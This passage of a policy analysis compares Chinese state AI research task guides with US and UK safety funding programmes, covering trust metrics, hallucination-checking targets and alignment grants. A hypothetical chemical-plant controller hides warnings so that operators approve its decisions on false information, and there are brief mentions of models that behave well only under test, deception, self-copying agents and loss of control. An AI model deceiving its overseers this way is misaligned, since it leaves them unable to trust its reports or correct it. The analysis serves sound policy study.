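Task 3.1 of 2022, on cooperation between people and machines in settings such as car cockpits, changed in the same direction between the draft and the final text. The draft required more than 80% accuracy in predicting how a complex situation will develop and more than 70% in inferring what the user intends. The final guide drops both figures and instead requires teams to raise users' trust in the system and the efficiency of the joint work by at least 20% each.

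A calmer voice or a more fluent explanation may be enough to make people trust a system more, even if it is no more reliable. Serious failures are often too rare for a user to notice. For example, a driver has an 82% chance of completing 20 trips without a failure if the system fails on one trip in 100, and a 98% chance if it fails on one in 1,000. Most drivers of either system would see no failures and might give it the same rating, even though the first system fails ten times as often.

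Safety depends more on whether people rely on the system when it is right and take over when it is wrong. A team could measure this by introducing known errors in a simulator and counting how often drivers miss them and how often they take over needlessly. The ministry required simulators in the shared-driving task but set no such target. The efficiency target in the 2022 task gives some protection, because a useless system would slow people down, but users can also save time by checking the system less.

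### Trust through law

In 2022 Task 5.6, on legislation, "trustworthy" refers to qualities that a user survey could not measure. The ministry wanted research on the transparency, fairness, inclusiveness, controllability and accountability of algorithms, leading to proposals for laws, for a system of algorithm audits and for grading AI products by risk. In an audit, an examiner checks how an algorithm works and how it affects people, so the public does not have to rely on the developer's word.

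Most of the targets are quantities of work. A team has to analyse at least ten existing legal institutions, cover at least three kinds of risk, assess the legal conditions in two industries and run five social experiments. The draft guide specified two draft legislative proposals and two technical standards, among other documents. In the final guide, the ministry merged these categories into a total of at least 20 proposals, standards, reports and similar items, so a team could reach the total mainly with reports.

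The winning team is hard to identify, and so is any law or standard that came out of its work. The problem it had to study is still being debated. Wang Yi (2026), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on making trust the purpose of AI legislation, that China's AI rules are scattered across different branches of law. Wang argues that this leaves gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others, and that China should write a dedicated AI law.

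### Hallucination and "mechanism alignment"

All six tasks in the first public batch of 2026 concern AI for scientific research. The programme office plans up to 18 projects to build agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. Task 4.1 is to provide tools that catch and repair errors in such systems. It mainly addresses hallucination, which is output that sounds convincing but is false or unsupported. It also covers tampering with a model's external tools and errors that grow as agents pass work to one another.

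The task's title includes "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), which means that a model's reasoning agrees with scientific mechanisms, such as how heat moves or how an enzyme works. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. An agent could reason correctly about chemistry while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, and no target in Task 4.1 addresses that possibility.

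Suppose an agent proposes heating water to 150 °C in an open flask and cites a paper in support. A tool of the kind that the programme office wants would work roughly as follows:

1. It picks out the important claims, citations and steps, and labels their risks.
2. It checks that the cited paper exists, traces the data behind the claim and looks for contaminated or outdated information.
3. It compares the plan with known mechanisms. Water in an open flask boils at about 100 °C, so the plan cannot work.
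4. It repairs the plan, perhaps by substituting a sealed pressure vessel, and records the evidence for the change.
5. It repeats earlier tests to make sure that the repair has not introduced new errors.

Comparing a plan with known mechanisms is probably the hardest part, because science advances partly by overturning accepted knowledge. A checker strict enough to catch errors may also reject a real discovery as a hallucination. This matters in practice because the programme office also expects the agent projects to deliver at least five scientific breakthroughs.

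| Function | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Tracing data to their source | 85% accuracy |
| Recognising outdated knowledge | 80% accuracy |
| Finding false citations | 90% detection rate and 90% accuracy |
| Finding and repairing known hallucinations, violations of scientific laws, unworkable plans and at least ten new types of security risk | 90% accuracy |
| Hallucination rate after repair, in the main uses | Down 15% |
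| Share of output that people can put into practice | Up 15% |

The citation target may be less strict than it looks, because the programme office did not specify what it meant by "accuracy". If 50 of 1,000 citations are false, a tool that finds 45 of them reaches the 90% detection rate. If accuracy means the share of all 1,000 citations that the tool classifies correctly, it may make 100 mistakes. It could then miss five false citations and wrongly flag 95 genuine ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms. If accuracy means the share of warnings that are correct, the tool can raise only five false alarms.

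The required fall in hallucination is just as unclear. For a model that hallucinates in 20% of its answers, a relative cut of 15% leaves a rate of 17%, while a cut of 15 percentage points leaves 5%. Only the relative reading works for models that start below 15%. But 17% would be a strangely weak goal, since a tool that found and repaired 90% of all hallucinations would bring the rate down to 2%. Perhaps the office expects the tools to do much worse in daily research than in tests. It also requires the model's general abilities to stay at least as good as before, so a team cannot simply make the model refuse difficult questions.

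The three competing projects will run for two years, so their final results are not due before 2028. The programme office requires each team to build its own benchmark covering at least ten specialised fields. Unless the office also gives all three teams the same unseen test, a team could reach 90% by writing easier questions, and the scores would be of little use for identifying the best tool.

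## How the tasks compare with other publicly funded AI safety research

Until about 2023, China and the United States funded much the same kind of public research on AI safety, which aimed to make models easier to understand, harder to fool and dependable enough to use in machines such as vehicles. Britain has since funded research on a different danger, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

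### American programmes up to 2023

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran its Explainable AI programme (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to make models explainable without losing much accuracy, and to help users understand them well enough to trust them to the right degree. Eleven teams built explainable systems for analysing data or controlling autonomous machines, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

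DARPA's teams tested their explanations on people to see whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, and did better work with an explanation than without one. Users generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The ministry's adoption target in 2020 Task 4.4, on tumour imaging, does not measure whether explanations improve users' work. However, the ministry required trials in hospitals, while many of DARPA's participants were online workers doing laboratory tasks.

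The closest American counterpart to 2020 Task 2.1, on AI safety theory and verification, is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which DARPA announced in 2019. "Deception" here means people fooling a model, for example by sticking a printed patch on an object so that a detector overlooks it. Both DARPA and the ministry wanted a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a testbed for comparing them. DARPA's teams publicly released their test platform, Armory, in 2021, along with attack and defence tools and photographs of adversarial patches, so outsiders could rerun the tests. The targets of Task 2.1 include a contest platform but no public release.

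The Chinese task was broader in one respect because it also covered formal verification and joint checking of software and hardware. DARPA funded similar work on vehicles and aircraft through a separate programme, Assured Autonomy.

The US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with up to $20 million in funding, part of it from the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It awarded the first $10.9 million later that year. The programme aimed to establish high confidence that a whole system was safe, including in rare events and on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could also examine a model's internal logic for unexpected behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. This would help detect a model that behaves well only during testing, though the programme did not focus on that danger.

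None of these three American programmes had value alignment as its main subject, so if the guides up to 2022 were narrow in this respect, comparable US public funding was too.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two priority questions. One is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt to. The other is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both questions concern threats from the AI system itself, whereas in GARD and Task 2.1 the threat comes mainly from an attacker or an unforeseen input.

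The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute named the first 60 grant holders. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and 101 reached the second stage, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant is about £450,000, or roughly 4 million yuan, which is close to the 5 million yuan that the ministry offered each young scientist under 2022 Task 1.1.

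The Alignment Project is only partly a public programme. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the project's other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

The institute describes three of the projects in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own account, to reduce the risk of deception and hidden agendas.
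- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. One idea is to design what a system remembers and what it forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope that developers can use it to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on, and steer it away from misaligned ones.

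The British and Chinese programmes also select work differently. Applicants to the Alignment Project proposed their own research and deliverables, and shortlisted teams had about four weeks to improve their plans with an expert from the institute before a separate panel assessed them. China's ministry usually set the content and targets before anyone applied. The British approach suits a field that still lacks good measures, since a funder cannot reasonably require 90% accuracy in detecting hidden goals until there is an agreed way to count them. However, it makes the 60 projects harder to compare, and teams that help to write their own milestones may choose easy ones.

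The UK AI Security Institute originally planned to open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. By August, according to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Its earlier schemes include a Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project for work on misuse, safeguards and other security problems, according to its *Grants* page.

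HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announces the newest British funding, an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. This is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund, but the Treasury did not say how much of it, if any, will go to outside researchers working on alignment.

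### "Loss of control" in the 2018 guide

The guides mention loss of control in 2018 Task 1.6, on "hybrid-augmented intelligence" with a human in the loop. The ministry wanted researchers to combine human judgement with machine intelligence to prevent "decision risk and system loss of control" (决策风险和系统失控). Teams had to model the task, the surroundings and human behaviour under uncertain and changing conditions, develop learning methods that include a person, and find ways to evaluate the combined system. The ministry planned up to three projects. It set no target for how often a person should be able to regain control.

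According to the text, the danger comes from the limitations of AI technology. 失控 is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car, and it seems to have that sense in the task.

A chemical plant's automatic controller that has learned only from normal operation might respond to a stuck valve by continuing to add heat, because that always restored the pressure in the past. An operator who understands the plant would see the mistake and shut it down. The controller fails because it lacks the ability to handle the situation, not because its goal conflicts with the operator's, so a more capable controller would be safer.

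Suppose training has rewarded a more capable controller for high output, and it has learned that operators stop production when they see a warning, so it hides the warning. The operator still approves the controller's decisions, but based on false information about the plant. This problem gets worse as the controller becomes more capable, because it gets better at hiding things. Task 1.6 relies on people understanding complex problems better than the system does, so it offers little help once the system understands the plant better than the operator does.

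The ministry came somewhat closer to the question of goals in 2018 Task 1.5, on how intelligence emerges in large groups. It expected researchers to use incentives to make the groups' behaviour predictable and their goals possible to guide. Bergemann and Morris are also working with incentives, but they apply them to an AI system whose behaviour may need controlling, while Task 1.5 is about getting many participants to contribute to a shared result.

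### Chinese grants that name alignment

The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, has used "alignment" (对齐) in its usual AI safety sense. Its 2024 call on generative AI offered six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan (about £55,000) each. One of the six research directions was value and safety alignment for large models. The foundation wanted methods that reflect human values, generalise well, withstand attacks and train stably. Another direction, on automatic evaluation, included tests of whether a model's output is harmless.

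The entire call was worth 3 million yuan. The foundation did not promise one grant per direction, but if each direction received one, alignment received 500,000 yuan, about the size of the smallest grants from the Alignment Project.

The foundation's next call, for projects in 2025 and 2026, was much larger. It offered 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects in 12 directions, grouped under data science, generative AI, and governance and safety. The governance and safety theme has three directions:

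- Evaluating AI agents, including risks in how they perceive, plan and work together.
- Making models controllable from within, by analysing their neurons and detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour. This direction also includes watermarks to protect the owner's copyright.
- Recognising AI-generated content and aligning models with values and ethics. The foundation lists the principles of safety alignment, red-team testing (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) and fairness.

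An even split across the 12 directions would give the whole theme just under 9 million yuan, and alignment would get a fraction of that. However, while Major Project applicants normally have to cover all the content of a direction, these applicants did not, so a team could work on alignment alone without also building a detector for generated images.

Despite the title of the foundation's programme on explainable and generalisable AI, most of the projects it plans for 2026 are to apply AI to subjects such as fusion reactors, aircraft engines and the study of diseased tissue. The programme's stated purpose, in both the 2025 guide (available in English as CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*) and the 2026 guide, is to overcome the poor robustness and explainability of deep learning. For 2026 it plans about five projects of 2 million yuan each and about four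 of 3 to 5 million each, a total of 22 to 30 million yuan. "Alignment" appears only in the technical sense of matching different kinds of data, such as tissue images and written reports.

One of the larger projects is nevertheless relevant to safety. The foundation wants researchers to explain how large models change during training, including what makes them favour memory or reasoning and why their errors sometimes jump. They must check some of these findings on models with at least a billion parameters. Silverstein and Ganguli are working on a closely related problem with British alignment funding. The foundation presents its project as a guide to better training and new model designs, so the project could produce results useful for alignment without being labelled alignment research.

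### Had China made a major investment?

In January 2024, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* reported that Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, had found that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, through either the foundation's grants or government plans. The article added that a new grant programme for generative AI might signal a change. The programme was probably the foundation's 3-million-yuan call, which opened for applications the day after the article was published.

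Concordia may have overlooked 2020 Task 2.1, which had AI safety as its main subject. If the task received the 2020 guide's average of 25 million yuan, its total funding, including matching funds, would have been about 75 million yuan, or 25 times that of the foundation's 2024 call. Robustness and verification are established parts of safety research, and methods for proving what a network will do could become useful for more advanced systems.

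But the size of any award is unknown. The task also concerned much smaller networks than today's language models, while Sixth Tone's article is mainly about keeping advanced AI under human control. Concordia's judgement was fair for research of that kind, but too sweeping if "safety research" includes protection from attacks and proofs about ordinary neural networks.

Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who worked on making models interpretable, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding.

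Concordia's judgement is almost three years old and predates the 35-million-yuan call, so it may not reflect the organisation's current view. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the 2026 edition of its State of AI Safety in China report came out on 14 July, and Concordia discussed safety funding again in October.

China has no obvious counterpart to the British institute as a research funder. Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as the country's equivalent of an AI safety institute. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represents China abroad and did not appear to be set up for substantial work at home. Its launch is therefore not evidence of new research funding.

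### What each programme covers

In the table's second column, "absent" means that the subject does not appear in the openly available guides. The missing guides may contain other tasks. The last column shows whether the subject appears in other Chinese funding calls, research or policy.

| Subject | Major Project guides | XAI, GARD and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | UK Alignment Project | Elsewhere in China |
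|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2018 Task 1.1; 2020 Task 2.1; 2021 Task 2.6 | Main subject of GARD | Relevant where it helps to control misaligned systems | A leading subject of safety papers |
| Verification | 2020 Task 2.1 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Included, for example as one component checking another | Foundation's 2025–2026 call names incomplete verification as a problem |
| Explainability | Several tasks from 2018 on | Main subject of XAI | Included, as reasoning that people can inspect | Foundation's explainable AI programme |
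| Privacy | 2021 Task 2.6 | Not a main aim | Not a main aim | Foundation's 2025–2026 call, for AI agents |
| Value alignment | Absent | Not a main aim | Main subject | Both foundation calls |
| Human oversight of systems more capable than people | Absent | Not a main aim | Included | Some local governments call for research on aligning human-level AI |
| Deception by models | Absent | Not a main aim; GARD concerns deception of models | Included | Research papers |
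| Dangerous-capability tests | Absent | Absent | The institute runs these tests itself | Tests at state-backed institutions |
| Loss of control | 2018 Task 1.6, through the limits of the technology | Only as unsafe behaviour in general | Main subject | Research papers and government policy |

Chinese researchers work on every subject the guides omit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, counted about 18 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, up from seven in 2023. Most were on alignment or robustness. The number of research groups publishing regularly in the field rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024.

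Later work includes papers on deception by AI (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #21*) and on measuring how readily AI agents copy themselves (*AI Safety in China #23*). State-backed institutions also test models for dangerous abilities. According to Singer and colleagues, some of these tests examine whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the testing is not always clear.

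These papers are not proof of state funding dedicated to AI safety. Companies run some of the laboratories, and university researchers can write about safety while working on a grant for something else. Fu's account suggests that some of these researchers did so largely on their own initiative.

The overlap with XAI, GARD and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems suggests that the guides describe a programme of engineering assurance, which means finding faults, resisting attacks and giving users reasons to rely on a system. An American researcher from any of these programmes would find most of 2020 Task 2.1 familiar. Hospitals and carmakers need this work however frontier AI develops, so it would be unfair to dismiss it for not addressing superintelligence.

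The guides leave out the risks that grow with a system's capability. This omission is harder to excuse in 2026 than in 2020, because by the time of the 2026 guide Britain had a fund for alignment and the foundation had issued two calls that named alignment. In Task 4.1, the programme office still used "alignment" only to mean agreement with scientific mechanisms, in a batch of projects meant to give AI agents a larger part in research.

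Officials may have considered these risks and given them a low priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that human-level AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. The think tank does not set the Major Project's tasks, and the government's view may have changed. In September 2026, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. The first 2026 batch was already open by then, so later guides will better show whether that concern affects research funding.
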